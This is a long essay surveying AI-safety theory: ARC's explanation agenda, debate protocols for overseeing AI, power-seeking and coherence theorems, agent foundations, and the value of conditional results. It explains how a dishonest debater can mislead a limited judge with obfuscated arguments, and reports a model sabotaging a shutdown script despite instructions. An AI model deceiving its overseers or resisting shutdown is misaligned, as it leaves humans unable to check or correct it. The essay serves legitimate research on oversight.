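David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year, lost confidence in its agenda without a refutation and explains why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. His posts cover both finding explanations and using them for the two intended applications. One difficulty is how to score an explanation. A longer explanation can account for more of a network's behaviour, so ARC needs a rule for how much extra length each improvement is worth. A network's success also depends on facts about the world that its weights only partly record. Defenders of the agenda reply that training itself somehow makes such trade-offs, since it finds networks that generalise instead of memorising every case. Their reply gives a reason for hope but doesn't supply the rule. ARC recommended the posts to its own readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

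*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Under that assumption, refuting any of the strong versions would also refute the weak one.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* proposes this goal and introduces the "matching sampling principle", a partly formal statement of the belief that this is possible. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the principle led to many concrete technical problems, and the accounts that Matolcsi was criticising omit much of what ARC now considers central. An advantage of the new goal is that researchers can test it on one kind of network at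 a time.

### Two debaters and a limited judge

People can't check everything a capable AI system produces, so in 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge. They also proved that debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

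The idea behind such results is repeated halving. Suppose one debater, Alice, reports the outcome of a computation with 2^20 steps, about a million, and states what was in the computer's memory at the halfway point. If her outcome is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half with an error. They split that half the same way, and after 20 rounds a single step is left, which the judge can check.

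The 2018 theorem still holds when some steps of the computation consist of asking a person for a judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the best-known theorem about a single prover, IP = PSPACE, does not carry over to such computations, which is why researchers brought in a second debater.

But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Bob needs that power to find the half that contains the error. Real debaters have limited power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest one can exploit this by giving an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast primality test to learn that x is composite, so Bob knows Alice is lying.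 But to prove it he must choose a range that contains a factor, and nobody has published a fast way to find one on an ordinary computer. To the judge, the debate looks just as it would if x were prime. Debaters in Barnes's experiments also made such arguments without being prompted to.

A 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate avoids these obfuscated arguments, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting why every part of the code works.

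### Letting Bob be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the repeated splitting but no longer required Bob to find the error.

1. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives each one a probability of being true, which may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
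4. The debate continues with that subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges the last one.

In each round, Alice wins points if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in a conflict in a late round gains more than she could have lost in earlier rounds.

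Suppose Alice is lying and has hidden one false subclaim among ten, without knowing which it is. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick, he will be off by about one point in the next round, so she gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for every kind of obfuscation and any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The proof shows only that this Bob exists, because it obtains him by a training procedure that nobody could run. Every step requires the true answers, so real training would have to produce him some other way. Bob's size also grows exponentially with q, so each claim must have only a few subclaims.

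An honest Alice needs something more. Suppose her claim rests on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice has hardly anything to attack.

The stability assumption rules this out. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, his implied probability for the main claim is within ρε of the truth. In the example, ρ is 100.

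This is the corrected definition, from a revision of July 2026. The 2025 version limited Bob's error on each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, which ruled out errors that occur together. Suppose Alice's claim is true if at least two of three subclaims are true, and all three are. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, he gives Alice's claim only a 2.8 per cent chance of being false. But he can instead give a 15 per cent chance that exactly two subclaims are false, with every pair equally likely. He then still gives each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false, but gives Alice's claim a 15 per cent chance, so ρ is 1.5.

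If Alice can split her claims stably and answer every subclaim herself, then by the theorem she does best by answering all but a small fraction of questions correctly. If she can't, she still gains nothing by lying, so the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that the guarantee holds only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium, and that nobody knows how to limit the damage from the remaining errors. In some settings a single wrong answer is too many, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 still means about 100 wrong answers in a million.

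### The price of stability

A new protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the second catch in theory. Alice states an answer to every subclaim, and Bob calculates her argument's sensitivity, ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

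Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim, so ρ is about 4. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, as few as one of them may not, so Bob's chance may be only 1 in 50, and ρ is 50.

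With five levels of subclaims and a ρ of 4 at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a lie, and about 3,100 debates are enough to catch it with 95 per cent probability. Checking everything would mean judging 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, final claims. With a ρ of 50, it could take more than 300 million debates to catch the lie even once on average.

Honesty is the best strategy for both players on every question here, whatever the other does. Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together, and doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

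Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can learn a person's answer only by asking. If ρ is at least 4 at each of five levels, a checker that is right 95 per cent of the time needs more than 900 human judgements, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. The proof assumes that all the final questions are different. Cleverer debate rules therefore cannot remove the stability assumption. To remove it, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how human judgements are related.

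A stable argument may make the second debater unnecessary. Chen and colleagues give protocols with a single AI system for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The protocol that needs the fewest human answers uses only about 1/ε of them, but it is secure only against provers with limited computing power. It also needs the whole computation laid out in advance, while debaters can invent their subclaims as they go. For unstable computations, researchers proved in 2025 that no single-prover method of this general kind always works.

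### Which questions have stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that their work doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and some clearly lack obvious ones. In a reply to their post, Barnes pointed out that their definition of a stable argument excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she first used to describe obfuscation. She also gave the example of an AI system that has learned to translate a language without paired texts. It might produce the right translation but have no compact, stable argument for it that a person could follow.

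Independent evidence can make a debate stable. If every human judgement in an argument has enough separate pieces of evidence behind it, Alice can replace the judgement with a majority vote, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the result is stable. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Thirty papers that all analyse the same faulty dataset may count as only one piece of evidence, and then a stable debate can reach the wrong answer with high confidence. Systematic human bias causes a similar problem, because all these theorems assume that the person's judgement is correct.

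Tests on trained systems have only begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end trial of prover-estimator debate with language models, using questions about long texts, with answers that can be verified. They present the trial as a study of misaligned incentives.

### What partial success would be worth

An algorithm that works for only one family of networks would still be useful to ARC, because it could estimate those networks' failure rates whether or not the no-coincidence conjecture is true. Developers could test it against random sampling on common failures, but not on the one-in-a-billion failures they need it for. They would have to trust that a method that works for common failures also works for rare ones.

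Partial explanations are less useful for anomaly detection. ARC wants to explain networks in their entirety. If an explanation covers only 90 per cent of a model's ordinary behaviour, a detector that flags everything unexplained will raise so many false alarms that people will soon ignore it, while one that lets unexplained behaviour pass could miss sabotage.

It is easier to tell where the debate guarantee applies, because stability is a property of each argument. Bob can calculate ρ before the debate starts, so developers can find out which arguments are stable enough to check with little work. But when Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive, the judge learns nothing about whether her claim is true. This is a problem for a long informal argument that a new AI system is safe to release, if every step is necessary and only a person can judge it, but it hardly matters for mathematical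 proofs, since Lean can check every step.

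## Theorems about agents that training may not produce

Debaters can calculate whether an argument is stable enough for the debate guarantee to apply, but nobody has a similar test for the best-known theorems about power-seeking agents. The agents in these theorems exist in the simplified worlds that the theorems cover, so the theorems are not vacuous. However, training may never produce a system that closely resembles such an agent.

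### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Alignment researchers had long suspected that intelligent agents with almost any goal would try to gain power and avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model is a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to the next state, sometimes randomly. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1.

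Suppose an agent can press a red button or a green one. The red button leads to a single end state, Off. The green button leads to a room where the agent chooses between two end states, Left and Right. The agent stays in its end state forever and collects that state's reward at every step. If it cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, it should choose the end state with the highest reward. If the three rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so pressing green is optimal two times in three. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward in Off with the reward in the room, so each button is optimal half the time.

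Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward at s, V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can earn starting from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, Off has power 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward it finds there. The room has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Pressing green therefore keeps more power than pressing red. (The most powerful choice isn't always the optimal one, and the paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.)

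The main theorems don't need independent rewards. Any three different rewards, say 10, 4 and 1, can be assigned to Off, Left and Right in six ways. Off gets the 10 in two of them, and green is better in the other four. The paper defines "most" by this kind of count, taken over the rearrangements of any given reward function. The proof swaps the rewards of Off and Left. If red is strictly better, Off has the highest reward, so the swap makes green strictly better. No two rearrangements become the same one after the swap, so at least as many favour green as favour red. The same argument works in larger environments whenever the long-run options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another.

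Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so agents that maximise average reward avoid it under most rearrangements of the reward function. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. The swap argument guarantees only that agents avoid shutdown under at least half of the rearrangements. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three quarters for one small example, and suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

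### What a count of goals can show

The philosopher David Thorstad has two papers on what follows from these theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger premise, namely that many kinds of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Power in the theorems is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales can seek it. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

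Thorstad also doubts that rearrangements are informative about real agents. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The four values can be rearranged in 24 ways, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. This doesn't mean that the person came close to being a criminal, because the values people get from their upbringing aren't random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad makes the same point about designers, who choose rewards with some judgement. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged this, but warned that good rewards might still be hard to specify.

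Thorstad also objects that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. The environment could include a region called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and where all it can do is count sheep. If Dreamland adds seven end states to the red and green buttons, for a total of ten, then entering it is optimal for seven out of ten reward functions. If real agents would behave this way, engineers could make them harmless by offering them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because they see little difference between the Dreamland states, then counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do about shutdown.

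A similar problem came up in online discussions with Turner. Suppose each state also records every button the agent has pressed, including those pressed after shutdown, when they do nothing. Shutdown then leads to as many histories as survival does, so survival loses its advantage. Turner agreed, and added that most goals over such detailed histories favour no particular behaviour unless something restricts the goals.

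So the theorems need a further premise about which differences between states affect a trained system's preferences. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn reasonable values, but that is also an empirical premise, and his evidence for it is thin. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the right reasons. The answer shows that the model can state the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would act.

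*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the older idea that power is a goal many agents share, but argues that the idea predicts little because in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others. The idea becomes more useful for prediction if agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had objected to the whole approach of studying optimal policies in an early exchange with Turner. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, an AI that played it well. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so Ngo thought studying it would mislead people about systems that are skilled but not optimal. Turner disagreed at the time but later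 wrote that Ngo had been right.

Turner himself goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it, and is not usually something the trained system wants. Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but typically only if the learner keeps trying every action. A learner may avoid some actions, as a person who expects a drug to be addictive can choose not to try it. Thorstad describes an agent whose training rewarded opening chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The optimal policy for its reward function would open the chests, so a theorem about that policy would not describe this agent.

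By 2023 Turner thought one of his own accounts of the theorems was correct in its narrow claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. He still thought the theorems might apply to goals that a trained system represents internally and uses to plan. For instance, the key-collecting agent might have reason to avoid shutdown so that it could collect more keys.

Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others. Suppose an agent accepts any end state with a reward of at least 3 and picks at random among those that qualify. With rewards of 10, 4 and 1, it ends up in Off one time in three, averaged over the six rearrangements, as often as an optimal agent does. Even an agent that always picks the worst end state presses green in four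 of the six rearrangements. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that presses red whatever the rewards are, because that agent is not retargetable.

This result does not require perfect agents, but it still relies on rearranging rewards. Turner later called it unrealistic to assume that designers might equally well have chosen any rearrangement. Designers reward features such as eating dots or scoring touchdowns, not arbitrary lists of states. Another later result, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training and concerns what such goals favour in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that one result of this kind replaces the idealisation that agents are optimal with one about which goals training can produce.

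Experiments on current models have not settled the matter. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 out of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that, in a similar set-up, the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Confusion about the instructions therefore explains at least part of the behaviour. In September 2026 *The Veto Variable* still called it an open empirical question whether frontier systems represent shutdown internally as a cost.

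### Agents that nobody can exploit

Coherence theorems offer another reason to expect powerful systems to resemble idealised agents. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth summarises them as showing that a strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility unless it is dominated, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, will pay a penny for each swap and end up three pence poorer with the item they started with.

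The best-known theorem in this area, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four premises.

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one it prefers.

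An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it gave every outcome a number and maximised the average. Most of the dispute is about completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo. If €10 is added to the week in Rome, it still has no preference between Rome and Oslo, although it prefers Rome with €10 to Rome without. No utility function fits these preferences, because if Oslo had the same utility as both versions of Rome, the two versions would have the same utility as each other.

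Such an agent might swap Rome with €10 for Oslo, then swap Oslo for plain Rome, and lose €10. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that it can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up Rome with €10, it then refuses plain Rome. Thornley concluded that the theorems people usually cite do not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is correct, but it assumes completeness and doesn't involve exploitation.

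Rohin Shah, a co-author of the power-seeking paper, pointed out a different weakness in 2018. If outcomes can be entire histories of the world, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches forever maximises the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it does so and 0 to all others. The conclusion therefore restricts behaviour only if we also restrict what the agent's utility can depend on.

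### Whether selection supplies the missing premise

Wentworth responds to this kind of gap by studying the process that produces agents. A selection theorem describes what kinds of agents natural selection, training or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Other things being equal, selection should favour a strategy over any that it dominates. One such result began when Wentworth tried and failed to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. He found that the conclusion is weaker when agents have internal memory. Such an agent behaves like a committee whose members have different utility functions, and it avoids a strategy only if some alternative would be better for at least one member and worse for none.

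Wentworth and Lorell argued in 2023 that selection would often push such a committee towards complete preferences. Suppose it has two members, each with a veto. A fair coin will decide which of two deals becomes available. One gives the first member 3 points and takes 1 point from the second, and the other does the reverse. If the members wait for the coin, one always vetoes the deal and both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either deal, each expects to gain 1 point. After this agreement the committee acts like a single agent that maximises the sum of the two scores.

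This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards completeness, but only if training presents such choices and rewards both scores. Designers can also train against completeness. Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown. In 2024 he and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between run lengths and still do well at whichever length they got. The criticism of the coherence theorems led to this design idea by identifying the premise that designers might try to keep an agent from satisfying.

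Wentworth concedes that neither the assumptions nor the conclusions of coherence theorems quite fit real agents. The theorems take the list of possible bets as given, and they describe behaviour without showing that anything like a utility function exists inside the system. A reviewer of Wentworth's post nevertheless compares the hoped-for theorems with a result about sorting. Ten items can be in 3,628,800 different orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so any program that sorts them by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. The comparison with sorting assumes that someone can do the hard part, which is to find an equally simple description that real AI systems satisfy.

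### Does agent foundations have a subject?

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, defends the field in *Agent foundations* (2025) as the study of a real phenomenon, powerful agents, that hasn't occurred yet. He considers the field neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He believes researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules of learning algorithms, and need to work out what follows from them. He points out that people designed general-purpose programming languages before general-purpose computers existed, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers did.

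In the longest reply to Altair's post, a commenter rejects the claim that there is nothing to experiment on, because humans are intelligent and sometimes act like agents, and current AI models are cheap to test. If a theory explains nothing about either, its critics have little reason to trust it about the first very powerful systems. The commenter also calls the computing analogy a selection effect, since people remember the few intuitive ideas that turned out to have an elegant theory and forget the rest. Another commenter compares the field to string theory, which concerns energies far beyond the reach of any experiment.

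Altair answered that he constantly checks whether his assumptions match reality, and that he wants a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work he didn't yet have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. Until then, outsiders have little to judge the approach by. *How theory can help AI safety*, from the research group Dovetail, also acknowledges a gap on a central question. Suppose an AI system roughly maximises a utility function that differs slightly from human values. How good or bad should we expect the future to be? Many researchers' views about AI risk depend on the answer, but Dovetail says theorems to support any answer are "entirely absent".

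The dispute is older than these posts. In 2018 Ngo questioned what he called realism about rationality, the belief that intelligence has a simple, precise theory, as momentum does in physics. He thought intelligence might be more like evolutionary fitness, a useful concept that no short equation captures. One reader replied with a story in which some astronomers assume that planets move in circles and others insist that nature is too messy for rules. The first group is wrong, but the people who find the right answer will build on its work, because the second group has no way to make progress. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that someone who wants to know what makes people happy or start-ups succeed may learn more from experiments than from elegant equations. He now largely accepts the view he criticised, though one expert's change of mind is not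 evidence that such a theory exists.

Failure to find a theory can't settle the argument, since researchers may have tried the wrong definitions. One proposal is to seek a principled refutation, modelled on Immanuel Kant's treatment of proofs that God exists. Kant listed what he took to be all the relevant concepts of God and argued that none had enough content to support a proof. Researchers could likewise list the levels of abstraction at which an agent can be defined. The most abstract definitions would hold in any universe with the same mathematics, while others would depend on our physics or on how particular machines work. They would then try to show that no definition at any level has enough content to prove what alignment needs. If the attempt failed at some level, that level would be a promising place to work. But the refutation would be conclusive only if the list were complete,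 and nobody has produced a complete list.

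## Estimating what a conditional result is worth

Researchers in agent foundations have to choose what to work on before anyone knows whether training will produce the agents in their theorems. Anyone who proves conditional results faces a similar choice, and a rough expected-value calculation can help.

### The calculation

Let p be the probability that the object exists, in whichever sense of "exist" the theorem needs. Then

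worth = pV + (1 − p)S + I − C.

V is the result's value if the object exists, and S is its value if the object doesn't. For example, after Ron Solomon proved that certain groups don't exist, mathematicians still found a use for part of the structure those groups would have had. I is the value of what we learn from the result about whether the object exists, and C is the effort needed to prove the result.

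The numbers in this example are invented. The proof of result A needs a new technique that also works on other problems, while result B is a routine deduction.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the object exists (p) | 10% | 60% |
| Value if it exists (V) | 50 | 50 |
| Value if it doesn't (S) | 40 | 0 |
| Information about existence (I) | 5 | 5 |
| Cost (C) | 15 | 15 |
| **Expected worth** | **31** | **20** |

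For A the sum is 5 + 36 + 5 − 15 = 31, and for B it is 30 + 0 + 5 − 15 = 20. A is worth more even though its assumption is probably false, because the technique is worth 40 points whether or not the assumption is true. If S were below about 28, B would be the better choice.

The 5 points for information could arise if B leads to an easy test of whether the object exists, and other researchers would otherwise put 12.5 points of effort into follow-up work that is worthless if the object doesn't exist. The test has a 40 per cent chance of saving them this effort, which is worth 5 points on average.

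People easily overestimate the chance that all of a result's assumptions are true when it needs several. If the four assumptions behind the 2020 construction of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66 per cent.

### Checks to run first

Some quick checks can improve these estimates. Here is a small theorem to consider. If a graph has seven dots and exactly three lines at every dot, then the dots can be coloured with at most four colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. We can prove this by colouring the dots one at a time. Each dot has lines to at most three dots already coloured, so at least one of the four colours is free.

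The first step is to look for a witness, even a trivial one. This graph cannot be drawn with seven dots. The corners and edges of a cube work with eight, but they are a witness for a different theorem. The smallest and most familiar objects are worth trying first. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, and the models proposed counterexamples to 70. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each counterexample. Of those from the first two rounds that passed, about 60 per cent were "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Some were as simple as five dots joined in a ring.

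The next step is to look for a contradiction among the requirements. For example, a graph with seven dots and three lines at each dot would have 21 line ends. Every line has two ends, so the total must be even, and no such graph exists. Each requirement can be met by itself, and the contradiction appears only when we combine them.

The theorem is therefore vacuous, but a weaker assumption would fix that. The proof never uses the number seven and requires only that every dot has at most three lines, which is true of millions of graphs. Logicians do a systematic version of this check, called reverse mathematics, to find which axioms a theorem needs. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), specialists have traditionally done this only many years after the original proof. If the proof is in Lean, a researcher can delete an assumption and see whether the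 proof still compiles.

The topologist William Thurston's geometrization conjecture says, roughly, that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind splits into pieces with standard geometries. By 1994 he had proved it for an important class called Haken manifolds. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he similarly advised people who used his methods to assume only that a space splits in this way, not that it is Haken. Theorems with this weaker assumption already applied to Haken manifolds, and when Grigori Perelman proved the whole conjecture in the early 2000s, they applied to every space it covers.

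It also matters whether the proof still works when the condition holds only approximately, and how large a constant multiplies the error. If no dot has more than 3 + e lines, the same argument works with 4 + e colours, so each extra line requires at most one more colour. A large constant can make a correct theorem useless. The first constant for natural latents was 1771, which made the result useless for yes-or-no data.

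The final question is what observation would refute the assumption. Here, counting line ends was enough. If researchers can't name any observation that would count against an assumption about trained AI systems, experiments won't help them estimate p.

### Assumptions that someone could refute

Cryptographers have studied this last check in the most detail. A security proof shows that either a system is secure or its assumption is false. Naor pointed out in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) that such a proof is hard to act on if nobody could demonstrate that the assumption is false. He ranked assumptions by how easy it is to publish a challenge that a successful attacker could solve.

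Suppose an assumption says that no efficient attacker succeeds with a probability above one in a million.

- **Efficiently falsifiable.** Naor's example is that factoring is hard. The challenge is short, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying. If only a few products in a million are easy to factor, though, one random product would almost never be an easy one. Naor's challenge instead gives a rule that picks out a large set of numbers and asks for two primes whose product is in the set. An attacker can search the set for an easy one.
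- **Falsifiable.** Naor knew of no such shortcut for the problem of undoing RSA encryption. The challenger has to write out about a million examples and ask for the answer to any one of them.
- **Somewhat falsifiable.** In some attacks on RSA-like problems, the attacker may first ask for solved examples of their own choice. No fixed list can anticipate these requests, so a tester has to run the attacker's program.
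- **None of these.** The knowledge-of-exponent assumption says that whenever a program produces a certain kind of pair of numbers, some similarly fast program produces the same pair along with the secret exponent behind it. A tester who receives a program that produces such pairs may have no way to show that the other program doesn't exist.

Naor acknowledged that the ranking ignores how long people have been trying to refute an assumption. An easily refutable assumption that nobody has tested may deserve less trust than an older one that is harder to refute.

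He also worried about circular arguments. A cryptographer can invent a signature scheme and prove it secure under an assumption that amounts to little more than "this scheme is secure". Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complained of a sharp increase in new assumptions, some hard to separate from the schemes that use them. They wanted cryptographers to rely on assumptions independent of the schemes.

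A circular theorem has a V close to zero, however high p is, because users learn almost nothing from it that they hadn't already assumed. Few people try to break a tailored assumption, so its survival for ten years is weak evidence that it is true. A tailored assumption can still be a useful first step, as the newly invented maps behind the earliest iO candidates were.

Oded Goldreich argues in *On Cryptographic Assumptions* that cryptographers should always state the condition a result depends on, and that "iO implies X" may be better than "we can do X, based on assumption Y", where Y implies iO. The first wording still holds if Y fails.

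### Do unproved claims stall a field?

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn warned that unproved claims can do lasting damage. If a famous mathematician announces a theorem, gives an incomplete argument and takes full credit, other people can't safely build on it. They also have little reason to complete the proof, since they would only be filling in someone else's details. Jaffe and Quinn called the outcome a "dead area". They blamed Poincaré's brilliant but sketchy 1895 paper for the fifteen or twenty years that passed before topology really developed.

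Jaffe had experienced a smaller case himself. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos, announced a result in quantum field theory that Jaffe was also working on. Two years later no proof had appeared, so he, James Glimm and Thomas Spencer resumed their own work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later withdrew their announcement.

Jaffe and Quinn's remedy was to label unproved claims "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and to reserve a large share of the credit for whoever proves them. They place results of the form "if A is true, then X, Y, and Z follow" between speculation and traditional mathematics, and mention them among the success stories. A conditional result already carries the right label, because the "if" marks the unproved part and leaves the credit for proving it unclaimed. It becomes dangerous when people quote the conclusion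 without the "if".

In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, the historian Jeremy Gray pointed out that labels don't help with honest mistakes, because someone who believes they have a proof won't call it a conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell's failed proof about natural latents was a mistake of this kind. Atiyah, in the same set of replies, agreed that people should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but he found the original article "too authoritarian" and thought that new subjects need a looser style at first.

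Jaffe and Quinn had named Thurston's theorem about Haken manifolds as a claim that became a roadblock. Thurston's reply is now famous for its argument that mathematicians should measure success by how much they help people understand, not by how many theorems they get credit for. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget he was defending his own work. He said he had proved the theorem in full and that other mathematicians were using it without trouble.

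Thurston's main evidence is a comparison between two fields. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and students heard that he was "cleaning it out". Plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from, and newcomers saw little credit left to earn. When he worked on three-dimensional manifolds, he instead sent notes explaining his way of thinking to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish proofs. Other people found their own proofs, and the subject flourished.

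This is Thurston's own memory of two cases, and he had a reputation to defend. But it shows that proved theorems can also cause people to leave a field. In both accounts, people stayed away when they expected no credit for the remaining work. Thurston's experience is most relevant to S, the value a conditional result keeps if its assumption is refuted. A technique survives only if other people can learn it, so a researcher who expects the assumption to fail should spend extra time explaining the method.

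### What AI provers change

AI provers can settle some existence questions quickly and cheaply. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, all already written in Lean. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, the best model on the full set proved or disproved 147. Its successful attempts cost about $10 on average. If every failed attempt used its whole budget, the total cost was about $127 per settled conjecture. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, a newer model settled 44 of a random sample of 100.

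Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, and harder ones cost far more. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes attempts on 68 conjectures with a version of GPT-6 Astra. The model settled five, and the computing cost more than $220,000 in total, or over $44,000 for each one settled.

It therefore makes sense to have an AI prover try to settle an existence assumption before anyone spends a year on its consequences. A failed $50 attempt is little evidence about a famous assumption, but such an attempt may quickly settle an obscure one. Faster answers also shorten how long a conditional result is useful, as with the October bound on the de Bruijn-Newman constant.

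A proof can settle whether an object exists without helping anyone understand it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb it, and making it part of the standard theory. If AI speeds up the early stages most, proofs will accumulate faster than people can digest them, which Tao calls "proof abundance". He suggests that a result shouldn't be published until its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

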